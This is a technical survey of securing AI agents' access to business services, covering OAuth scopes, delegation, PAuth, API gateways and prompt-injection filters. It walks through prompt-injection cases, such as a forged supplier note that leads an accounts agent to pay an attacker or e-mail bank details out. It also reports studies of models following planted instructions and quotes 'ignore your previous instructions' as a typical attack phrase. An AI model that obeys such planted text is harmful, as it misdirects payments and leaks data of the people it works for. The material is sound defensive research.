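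Revocation lets a company withdraw an agent's access when someone notices a problem. Surapani and colleagues list reasons to revoke a token besides a leak: the end or cancellation of a task, the removal of a tool, a new model or prompt, a strange pattern of calls, or a detected injection. OAuth is efficient because the server can validate tokens without consulting the authorization server, but if it never consults it, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. In Ganesan's proposed design, the company's identity system broadcasts revocations so that the agent's keys are destroyed at once, but nobody has yet built the full design. Most companies therefore have to rely on expiry to stop a revoked token, which is a second reason to keep token lifetimes short.

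### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the accounts agent asks a separate mail agent to write to Harlow Print. The simplest method is for the accounts agent to hand over its own token, but then the mail agent can create payments too. Surapani and colleagues describe how this leads to harm. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One message contains text that requests a payment. The first agent forwards the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the finance agent holds a valid credential for payments. The payment service authenticates the finance agent and pays. This is the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf.

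Token exchange, the standard that Jones sets out, offers a better method. The accounts agent or the mail agent presents the existing token to the authorization server and asks for a new one with fewer scopes. The new token could contain:

```
{"sub": "employee@company.example",
 "act": {"sub": "mail-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "accounts-agent"}},
 "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
 "scope": "mail.send",
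 "exp": (five minutes from now)}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` field identifies the agent now acting, and the inner `act` field identifies the agent that acted before it. The mail service can read from the token that the mail agent is writing for the employee, and the token can't be used for payments.

The standard permits this narrowing but leaves it to the company to require it. A request can also easily cover too much, because one that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. For example, a request for read and write access to the invoice and payroll services covers four permissions, including write access to payroll. Revoking the accounts agent's token does not cancel the new token issued to the mail agent unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

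Ganesan gives the missing requirement a precise form. Each delegation may only shrink the grant:

```
services(child) ⊆ services(parent)
actions(child)  ⊆ actions(parent)
expiry(child)   ≤ expiry(parent)
```

If every step satisfies these conditions, no agent in the chain can do more than the first. To verify this, a service needs a trustworthy record of the chain, which the standards do not yet supply. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating the path across several exchanges. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across the different kinds of token. Both documents are proposals for new standards, so a company that chains agents across several vendors today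 has to settle these details itself.

Ibrahim and Li doubt that tokens are the right tool, because a token's contents stay fixed after issue, while agents recruit other agents and change plans as they work. They would instead store each delegation as a relation in a database, with its conditions, and evaluate the whole chain whenever an agent makes a request. That would let a company end a delegation immediately, but it would also require an evaluation on every request, which OAuth was built to avoid. The extra work may be justified for payments but not for thousands of harmless reads.

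Narrowing an agent's OAuth scopes does not control what information it passes on. A mail agent with only the `mail.send` scope can still send out bank details if the accounts agent includes them in the instructions it gives the mail agent.

### Compromise and consequence

All these measures leave the model's decisions as they were and change only what follows from them. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the two separately. Let q = (a, r, x) be a request by the model, with an action a, a resource r and arguments x. Let I_t be the set of requests that task t permits, and Y(q, p) the outcome when the service applies authorization policy p. Then:

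```
C(q, t)    = 1[q ∉ I_t]
H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) · 1[Y(q, p) = executed]
```

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. C, for compromise, is 1 if the model requested something outside the task. H, for harmful execution, is 1 if the service also carried out that request. If a note on the Harlow Print invoice leads the agent to request the deletion of a supplier record, C is 1 whichever token the agent uses, but H is 1 only if the service deletes the record.

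Most tests of agent security run the whole agent once under each policy and compare how often attacks succeed. Because a model's choices vary, one policy may happen to face a deletion and another a harmless read. Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, removes this source of error. The model received a task, fetched some content and found a planted instruction in it. Hagverdiyev recorded its next request once, then submitted that same request under four conditions, resetting the simulated service each time:

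- a broad bearer token, valid and tied to the right audience but with no limit on actions or resources;
- a scoped token that listed the actions and resources the task permitted;
- the same scopes with DPoP;
- the same scopes with an external policy engine making the decision.

The 128 hand-written scenarios covered four domains (files, calendar, mail and payments) and four attack goals, with eight contexts for each combination. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, attempted every scenario ten times.

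| Model | Valid decisions after exposure | Requests outside the task | Executed under the broad token | Executed under each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

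The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the broad token let 1,649 of them through. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to scopes. The scoped conditions refused no permitted requests. DPoP and the policy engine added nothing to the plain scoped token here, because the scenarios involved no stolen tokens and all three conditions enforced the same list.

Hagverdiyev says zero is the expected result, because a program that compares a request with a list will refuse whatever is missing from the list. The experiment is more useful for showing that an agent can often be compromised without causing harm. Gemma 3 left its task in about half its decisions, and whether that did damage depended entirely on the token. A company that counted only completed attacks would see none under the scoped token and miss that the agent was following planted instructions about half the time.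 Refused requests are worth logging and investigating for this reason.

After each refusal the model made one more decision, and none of these decisions led to harm. The share classed as continuing safely ranged from 54% for Mistral with the plain scoped token to 100% for Qwen3, but "safely" meant only that the model took a permitted step or stopped calling tools. The experiment did not measure whether the model finished the user's task.

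A smaller test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated workplaces in which researchers plant instructions for agents. Llama 3.2 3B attempted three banking and three calendar tasks. By the benchmark's scoring, the planted instructions succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and 0 of 24 with the scoped one. The model completed the user's task in 5 of the 24 attacked runs with the broad token and 6 of the 24 with the scoped one. Without an attack, it completed 9 of 24 with either token. These results are weak evidence for scoping, because the model is too weak for anyone to deploy and in several runs never reached the planted text.

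The main experiment also has limits. One author wrote the scenarios and built the testbed, and the attacks were simple constructed texts. The models are far weaker than current commercial ones, and a side test with hosted models produced no compromised decisions to replay. These limits make the broad-token rates a weaker guide to how today's agents behave. They affect the zero rates less, because the scope check works the same way whichever model sends the request.

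A more serious limitation is that someone had written the scopes by hand, listing in advance the exact actions and resources that each scenario's task allowed. `payments.create` names an action but no resource or task, so the accounts agent's usual token lies somewhere between the experiment's broad and scoped conditions. The zeros apply to companies that can write such a list for each task, which is difficult, as *OverAct* pointed out about exact permission lists. Even then, some harm gets through; in an earlier pilot, an agent working within its scopes paid a legitimate bill twice.

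### The six cases

With its usual three-scope token, the accounts agent is well protected in only one of the six cases. In case 4, scopes do not stop the agent's script from sending stolen data to an outside server, because that server does not check the company's token. But if the script calls the company's own MCP server, that server applies the same check as it would to a normal tool call. Scopes therefore cover every route to a service that enforces them, unless the script finds a stronger credential on the machine.

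| Case | Do scopes stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletes a supplier record | Yes | The token has no scope for changing supplier records. An employee could still undo this by approving a step-up request. |
| 2. Pays the wrong account | No | The request is a payment, and the token permits payments. |
| 3. E-mails bank details outside the company | No | The token permits each step. A separate payment token without `mail.send` would stop it. |
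| 4. Acts by an unseen route | In part | Company services still check the token; outside servers do not. |
| 5. A tool changes after approval | In part | The hidden recipient passes under `mail.send`. A new function that needs a new scope would fail. |
| 6. Renews a subscription | No | The renewal is a payment, and the token permits payments. |

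## Authorizing a particular action rather than a kind of action

The scope `payments.create` lets the accounts agent pay Harlow Print €1,840, but it also lets the agent make any other payment. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap using terms from programming. An operator is the function a program calls, such as creating a payment. Its operands are the values it works on, here the payee, the amount and the account to debit. An operation is an operator together with its operands. The employee asked for an operation, but a scope names only an operator, so the server has no authorized payee or amount to compare with the request.

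Wording the task more carefully doesn't help, because the authorization server lets the employee decide only whether the agent may create payments, and the employee has to agree or abandon the task.

### Finer scopes

The obvious remedy is to define narrower scopes. Suppose the company has 200 suppliers and three bank accounts to pay from, and divides payments of up to €5,000 into 50 bands of €100. One scope for each combination makes:

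```
200 suppliers × 50 amount bands × 3 accounts = 30,000 scopes
```

Every new supplier adds another 150 scopes. A script could generate the list, but no administrator could check it by eye, and the scopes would still be too broad. The one that covers the Harlow Print payment permits any amount from €1,800 to €1,899.99, any number of times. If each scope covered a single cent amount, the company would need 300 million of them, and the agent could still pay the right amount twice.

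Some operands don't exist yet when the authorization server issues the token. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account. Nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance, and Chase, which has to check the payment, doesn't have that figure. The accounts agent would have the same problem if the employee told it to pay Harlow Print whatever remained after deducting any credit notes. A fixed ceiling would limit the damage but still allow any wrong amount below it.

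### Rich Authorization Requests

Nobody has to list the combinations in advance if the client can fill in the values when it asks for access. An OAuth extension from 2023, RFC 9396, allows this. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details`, which for invoice 4417 could contain:

```
[{"type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
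  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1840.00"},
  "creditorName": "Harlow Print",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "(Harlow Print's account)"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4417"}]
```

The authorization server shows these details to the employee. If the employee agrees, the server can put them in the token, and the payment service can refuse any other amount or payee. The authorization server may also fill in details that a request leaves out. In one example from the standard, an application asks for account information without naming any accounts, and the user picks them while giving consent. A company could use the same mechanism to fill in Harlow Print's account number from its supplier records. Otherwise the harness supplies the number, which may have come from a forged note, and the employee has to notice any error on the consent page.

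The company has to do most of the work, which includes defining each type of request, deciding how to display it and programming the payment service to enforce it. None of the common fields in the standard limits how often the client may use a permission, so the company must add its own field to limit a permission to one payment. Lodderstedt and colleagues give no general method for comparing two sets of details. A company that wants to ensure a delegated token never permits more than the token it came from must therefore write a separate comparison for each type of request.

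For invoice 4417 the employee confirms one payment, which is reasonable for the protection it gives. Sharma and colleagues argue that over longer tasks the scheme leads back to confirming every call, because each call needs its own details and each value must be known when the user approves it. This is true when later values depend on earlier results. To pay a quarter of the Citi balance, for example, the agent must read the balance, calculate the payment and ask the user to approve a figure the user never specified. The argument overstates the problem for routine batches, because RFC 9396 allows several entries in one request, so an employee could approve forty known payments on one page.

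*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes making that return trip easier. A service that rejects a call could send back the exact details it requires, which the harness could copy into a new request. The user would still have to confirm just as many requests.

### Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Zehavi's proposal is one of many now before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Its OAuth group held a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it. Anyone may submit a draft, which expires after six months unless renewed or replaced.

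*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine existing standards for agents, and an IETF working group has adopted it as the basis of its own document. It uses the term "mission" for an agent's task, but leaves out of scope how to translate a mission into the permissions it requires. That translation is needed to turn "pay invoice 4417" into a token that permits only that payment.

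Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, which tie a request to particular details such as an amount, so that a thief who finds a token in a log can't reuse it for a larger payment. A service creates the token after it receives a call, for use among its own internal components. If the agent requested the wrong amount, the token will contain that amount.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a way to translate a task into permissions. The harness submits a structured description of the task, and the authorization server derives a set of permissions from it. A person approves those permissions once, and every later token must stay within them. When the mission expires or someone revokes it, the server stops issuing tokens. In McGuinness's example, an agent reconciles a quarter's invoices and may post adjustments of up to $500.

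That limit applies to each action, not to the total. McGuinness leaves cumulative limits to an experimental companion document, and Surapani and colleagues list these limits among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. McGuinness also excludes any check on whether an action serves the mission's purpose. For agents that take consequential actions on their own, the draft calls for a separate layer that evaluates each action as it happens.

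Several other proposals exist, but none is a settled standard that a company could use to secure an agent this year. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, points out that two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose that the agent collect all the scopes a workflow needs and request them together. This spares the user several prompts, but the resulting token covers the whole workflow from the first step. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), whose authors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, covers agents that act on their own behalf but not those that act for a user.

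### Authorization and access control

Part of the difficulty is that companies use one set of rules for both access control and authorization. Sharma and colleagues use "access control" for rules that apply whatever the task is, and "authorization" for what one user has delegated for one task. Administrators write access control rules in advance, for example to cap every payment at $500. If the user then says to pay $100, that cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499.

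The terms are not settled. Surapani and colleagues use "authorization" for deciding whether a request is allowed under any policy, scope or delegation, and "access control" for the machinery that expresses and enforces the decision. Under their definitions, the $500 cap would also belong to authorization. Sharma's division is more useful for the accounts agent because it exposes a common mistake. A company that has set a limit of €5,000 per payment may believe it has controlled what the agent pays, when it has only capped the loss from a single wrong payment. The company needs the limit in case an employee asks for something it forbids, and a record of the task in case the agent does something the employee never asked for.

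### How PAuth derives the expected call

Sharma and colleagues propose to replace the scope with the task itself. In their system, PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a user who submits a task thereby authorizes the calls needed to carry it out, and no others. The services do the checking and do not trust the agent:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. A proxy sends the text to every connected server, along with the schemas of all the available tools.
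2. On each server, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The server never runs this program.
3. Conventional code extracts a slice from the program for each tool the server owns. A slice describes the call the server should expect, with the calculations and conditions on which it depends.
4. The agent works in any way it likes. Each server returns its results in signed envelopes, which pair a value with an expression showing how the server produced it.
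5. When a call arrives, the server recomputes what each argument should be and compares the results with the request. If they match, it runs the call. If they don't, it asks the user.

In the worked example, the user's task is to check whether a Citi credit card balance is over $1,000 and, if so, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. Chase derives a slice that amounts to this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
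assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
```

The agent calls Citi, which returns the balance in a signed envelope, ⟨1200, Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")⟩. The agent then asks Chase for a transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, sets `bal` to 1200, confirms that this exceeds 1000 and divides it by four to get 300.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to request $301, Chase finds the mismatch and asks the user whether to transfer $301 to Citi. Chase also asks the user about a transfer to John's account, but a request for $300 to Citi goes through without a question. The agent can't inflate the payment by reporting a balance of $4,000, because it would need Citi's signature on that figure.

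In general, let E be the set of values that the server has taken from envelopes with valid signatures. Each rule r compiled from a slice contains a tool, a condition and an expression for every argument:

```
accept(call)  if and only if, for some rule r of this task,
      tool(call) = tool(r)
  and condition_r(E) is true
  and argument_i(call) = expression_r,i(E)   for every i
```

An OAuth server checks something close to the first line and none of the others. PAuth's rule can also express computed values, which neither scopes nor RFC 9396 can, because the slice holds a formula and the server fills in the number during the run.

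The rule does not take into account what has already happened. Sharma and colleagues write that no permission remains after the task, but they do not describe a way to count earlier matching calls, and none of the attacks they test repeats a valid call. They leave each server to stop an agent from replaying an authorized call from another session. To prevent a second payment of invoice 4417, the payment service would need its own record that the first had gone through.

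### What AuthBench measured

The researchers tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built by adding shopping tasks to the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 100 harmless tasks in banking, office work, travel, messaging and shopping. Of these, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. For each task, the researchers replayed the correct run and then issued calls that departed from it by changing an amount or recipient, using a tool the task didn't need or skipping a condition. They issued 634 of these adversarial calls in total.

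| Version of the tasks | Harmless tasks accepted without a question | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined wording | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The researchers refined the tasks themselves. They added the new amount, 1200.00, to a task that asked the agent to update a rent payment. Another task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and they named the colleague and the channels. The score of 100 therefore applies to users who write complete instructions. For other users 71 is the better guide, though it comes from tasks simpler than much office work.

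"Blocked" here means that PAuth asked the user to approve the call. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so an adversarial call succeeds if the user approves it. No users took part in the tests.

The results were identical whether the tools ran inside AgentDojo or as separate MCP servers for OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent. GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in all the main runs, and three other models translated some of the tasks, all without error. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct. Apart from the statistical limits of a perfect score on 634 calls, the test did not include attacks on the model that performs the translation.

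### Objections to PAuth

People often write ambiguous tasks, and a server can't derive a precise rule from an imprecise request. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity and excessive permission are separate problems. Even if the task is to transfer exactly $100 to Bob, OAuth lets the agent transfer any sum to anyone. They add that an agent can reduce ambiguity by restating the task for the user to confirm. This reply is a sound criticism of OAuth, but it does less to show that PAuth is practical, because 29 of the 100 original tasks were ambiguous enough to lead to a question.

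Open-ended work is harder still to authorize, because an employee who asks the agent to sort out a dispute with Harlow Print can't say in advance which calls the agent will need to make. McGuinness suggests limiting such tasks with conditions that apply throughout, such as a single customer, a maximum amount and read-only access except for named actions. These conditions are less exact than a slice, but a company can write them before the work begins.

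PAuth also relies on a language model in the part of the system that everyone has to trust, which seems to bring back the weakness PAuth was meant to remove. The researchers respond that this model only translates, with no access to outside data, and that conventional code rejects any program that breaks the restricted grammar. After two failed retries, the server authorizes nothing. If the model makes a mistake, they expect the result to be an unnecessary question to the user rather than a successful attack, because a wrong rule would permit an attack only if its values happened to match those the attacker wanted.

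This reply works for random errors but not for systematic ones. One of their own slices refunds $10 that a friend has just sent. It searches the ten most recent transactions for an incoming $10 payment and takes the first match. If a stranger's $10 payment appeared earlier in the list, the rule would authorize a refund to the stranger.

The claim that nobody can inject instructions into the translating model is also doubtful. The model reads the schemas of every connected tool, including any from a malicious server. The proxy that delivers the schemas is untrusted too, and Sharma and colleagues describe a signature on the task text but none on the schemas. A tool description could therefore carry an instruction to the translating model, which writes the rules.

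*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) takes more precautions with a similar component, a separate model that decides which files and other resources a coding agent may use for a task. It restricts most of that model's input to text the user has written or approved. It also replaces parts of the agent's requests with meaningless tokens, because an attacker could sway the decision with a misleading file name. PAuth's translator can't work from meaningless names because it must know what each tool does, but a company could limit it to schemas that someone has reviewed.

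The scheme also seems to require every service to take part, since Citi has to sign the balance before Chase can check the payment, and both have to run a language model. The researchers respond that each server can adopt PAuth separately, and that a company can put a trusted proxy in front of a service that hasn't, to hold the OAuth tokens and make the checks. A proxy works for the accounts agent, whose invoices, payments and mail already sit behind one MCP server that the company controls. It works less well between companies, because a server that hasn't adopted PAuth carries out calls unchecked and doesn't sign its results, so other servers can't rely on them.

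Every participating service also receives the full text of the task. If the accounts agent's task includes both a payment and an e-mail, the mail provider can read about the payment. Sharma and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because a server can't verify that a call follows from a task it hasn't seen. Their reasoning is sound, but some companies will refuse to share the full task with every service.

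Finally, the user has to read each task carefully before signing it. The researchers assume users will do this, and argue that it is much easier than approving every call, including intermediate figures the user never mentioned. They are right for a short, concrete task, but the advantage shrinks when the agent rewrites the task. To avoid a question later, an agent may replace "the third address in my contacts file" with the address itself, highlighted for the user to confirm. If an attacker has edited the file, the only protection left is for the user to notice that the highlighted address is wrong. No one can sign a task that the agent starts by itself at night, unless an employee prepared it the day before.

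### Cases 2, 3 and 6

In case 2 the agent pays the right amount to the wrong account. The task names Harlow Print but gives no account number. If the payment service accepts only a supplier's name and looks up the account on file, PAuth catches a payment to a supplier with a similar name, because the payee doesn't match the task. If the service accepts an account number, the result depends on how the server's model translates the task. PAuth will catch a forged number if the slice takes the number from the supplier records, but it will authorize the payment to the attacker if the slice takes it from invoice 4417, because the envelope proves that the number came from the invoice, not that it belongs to Harlow Print. The employee can prevent this by writing "to the account we have on file", provided the server has a tool for looking it up. A token under RFC 9396 gives the same protection if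 the authorization server fills in the account from the supplier records.

PAuth handles case 3 well as long as the mail service takes part. Paying an invoice requires no e-mail, so the mail service has no matching rule and asks the employee before it sends bank details to an outside address. PAuth offers less protection when the task does require a message. The slice can fix the recipient, but no formula can predict text that a model writes, so PAuth marks that text as a value that nothing can match. The employee would have to approve the message and notice any account number in it. With RFC 9396, a company could define a permission that lists the allowed recipients, which would stop the message in case 3 but not one that sent the wrong details to a permitted recipient.

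The subscription renewal in case 6 isn't part of the task of paying invoice 4417, so under PAuth the payment service asks the employee about it. If a token names only the Harlow Print payment, the renewal is likewise refused or needs a new request. Either way, the agent can no longer commit the company unnoticed. But the question shows a vendor and an amount, and an employee who wants the invoices paid may agree without realising that the payment renews a contract. The employee may also lack the authority to sign contracts for the company. PAuth has no information about who has that authority, so access control has to supply any requirement that a manager approve new commitments.

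## Filtering an agent's traffic with API firewalls

The finer permissions described above work only if the service, or a proxy in front of it, can enforce them. A company can rarely change its bank's or mail provider's software, but it can put an API firewall between the agent and the service without changing either.

### Signatures, schemas and tool calls

A web application firewall (WAF) checks requests for signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. Suppose a request asks for invoice number `4417' OR '1'='1`. A badly written accounting service might paste this text into a database query. Because the added condition is always true, the database would return every invoice. A WAF has rules for such fragments and blocks the request before it reaches the service. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*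 that these rules match character patterns rather than meaning, and that a WAF evaluates each request in isolation.

An API gateway verifies the caller's identity using an access token, checks the structure of the request body against a schema, counts the caller's recent requests and forwards the request to one of a fixed set of services. The schema for a payment might require an amount with two decimal places and a three-letter currency code. A rate limit might allow the accounts agent twenty payments an hour.

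An agent gateway does similar work for tool calls. It parses MCP messages, so it can apply rules to a tool's name and arguments, such as refusing any `create_payment` call above €5,000. The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source gateway from Microsoft, scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent receives them, checks each call against the company's rules before it runs, and inspects each reply before it enters the agent's context. Microsoft measured less than a millisecond of added delay per call for typical sets of rules. As of April 2026, the toolkit evaluated each call separately and could not connect a series of allowed calls, so it would miss case 3 if the rules allowed each step.

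Gateways differ in what they cover. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes one from Lasso Security that enforces access rules from a central point, and another, MCP Guardian, that adds approval workflows. *MCP-38* (2026) compares security tools with a list of 38 threats to MCP systems. By its count, a proxy from Akto covers four of them and one from Promptfoo covers three. These counts are crude, because one threat may matter more than ten others, but a buyer can't assume that an "MCP gateway" covers any particular threat.

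A gateway can also change which tools the model has to choose from. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared seven gateways while adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to the agent's own. Four of the gateways list every tool, and the other three let the agent look up tools as it needs them. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on harmless tasks with both designs, but indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often through the gateways with lookup. Almost all of the difference came from attacks planted in tools, probably because a malicious tool description has no effect on a model that never loads it.

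### The fraudulent payment as a request

In case 2, a forged note on invoice 4417 announces new bank details, and the agent uses them. Its request looks like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (valid access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_payment",
   "arguments": {"invoice": "4417", "payee": "Harlow Print",
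                 "account": "(the attacker's account number)",
                 "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR"}}}
```

Suppose the company applies every conventional check, with the limits mentioned above:

| Check | What the firewall looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Fragments of database queries, scripts or system commands | None present |
| Schema | Required fields in the right format | All correct; the attacker's account is real, so its check digits are valid |
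| Token | Signature, expiry, audience and scope | Valid |
| Rate | No more than twenty payments an hour | Third payment this hour |
| Amount | No more than €5,000 | €1,840 |
| Destination | An approved service | The company's own MCP server |
| Tool | An approved tool | `create_payment` is approved |

The legitimate payment would differ from this one only in the account number. To detect the fraud, the firewall would need Harlow Print's real account number, which is in the supplier records, not in the request.

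*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested defenses against a similar weakness in ordinary web applications, where a user with a valid login requests something that belongs to someone else. ModSecurity, a widely used WAF, blocked 40% of 150 attacks of this general kind with its standard rules, but also 25% of 120 legitimate requests. Ndebugre's own proxy, which looks up the owner of the requested record in the application's database, blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 legitimate requests. Its median decision took about a millisecond because a language model handled only the few requests that the lookup could not resolve. The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated thirty times, so the test covered few kinds of attack.

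The same method would work for the payment. A gateway that retrieves Harlow Print's account from the supplier records and compares it with the account in the request would catch the fraud, whatever the note on the invoice said. But someone has to write that rule for payments, and a different one for every other action whose legitimacy depends on facts outside the request.

### Filters that judge meaning

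Some gateways offer a more general remedy, a filter that judges what a text means. The filter can screen what a tool returns before the model reads it, or screen the model's own calls before they go out. The cheapest filter is a small classifier that gives each text a score s between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score reaches a threshold θ:

```
flag(text)        =  1 if s(text) ≥ θ, otherwise 0
detection rate    =  attacks flagged / all attacks
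false-alarm rate  =  harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts
```

Lowering the threshold θ catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, and a single false alarm can stop an agent's whole task. If a task involves n tool replies and each has an independent probability f of causing a false alarm, the filter stops the task with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 1% and thirty replies, that probability is about 26%.

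*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen such classifiers on the replies that agents receive from tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline), without running a model. All the replies were harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and counted a reply as an attack if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains instructions planted in e-mails, tables and programming advice. The table shows six classifiers. The two false-alarm columns use each classifier's default threshold. The detection columns use the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

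| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo replies flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
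| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

In one banking task, the user wanted to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returned "Password updated." and PIGuard gave this harmless message a score of 1.00, which would have stopped the task.

Liu traces these differences to training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% score partly reflects material it had already seen. The Horizon-Labs classifier was trained on data that included injections planted in documents and tool replies. Liu searched that data and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. False-alarm rates carried over well from one agent benchmark to the other, but detection rankings did not. A company therefore learns little from a published detection score and should test a filter on its own agent's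 traffic.

A larger model can act as the filter and take the user's task into account. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each reply. At the same 1% false alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small classifiers caught.

The forged note in case 2 is harder to detect than most of these attacks. AgentDojo's planted texts address the model directly, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions", whereas the note that Harlow Print has changed banks contains only what an honest supplier might write. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that filters of this kind usually miss fully developed attacks, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. One 2025 attack, an e-mail disguised as a routine follow-up about a company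 restructuring, worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests with a particular user request.

### Rewriting, delay and conflicts with other controls

A filter can rewrite a suspicious reply instead of blocking it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove planted instructions from each reply and pass on the rest. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this cut the share of successful attacks from 58% to zero. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%, but on τ-bench it rose from 52% to 59%.

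They also tested a filter that removes any private information the task does not require from outgoing calls. In case 3, it could delete the bank details from the e-mail. By itself, the filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 18%, but it sometimes deleted information the task needed.

Filters based on models also take longer than fixed rules. The guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) had a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds and caught 88% of injections in English. The model chosen in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100% of harmless requests. When Ndebugre had language models decide every request, the median delay was 1.39 seconds with one model call and 2.9 seconds with several specialised ones. For a run with 200 tool calls, these medians add up to about 3 seconds, 19 seconds, 4.6 minutes and 9.7 minutes. A median also hides the slowest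 requests, so Vendrell Farreny and colleagues define added delay by the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish:

```
Δ = p95(time with the firewall) − p95(time without it)
```

Filters can also interfere with other defences. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, set out to build a secure harness for coding agents from existing products and tried a commercial content filter on Claude Code and Codex. The filter reacted in only one of nine tests designed for it, and neither agent's score improved, partly because both models already recognised many of the planted instructions. The filter also flagged another security tool, a scanner for skills, as an injection attempt and broke the scanner's workflow. Gore had to switch the filter off outside its own tests and left it out of the finished harness. This conflict shows that a company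 needs to test its controls together. The tests were basic checks of whether the filter worked at all, so they don't establish how well such products perform in general.

### Attackers who adapt

The detection rates above come from fixed lists of attacks. A real attacker can try again after a failure, so Liu treats the measured rates as upper bounds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own rewriting filter against stronger attacks, including some that a model revised repeatedly with knowledge of the defence. On AgentDojo's office-messaging tasks, the attack success rate against their filter rose from zero to 30%, while a competing filter, PromptArmor, let 75.5% through.

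*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a check on the model's replies in ordinary application code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Protecting particular secrets is easier than detecting a supplier's lies, because a company can search outgoing text for a password it already knows but has no list of the lies a supplier might tell.

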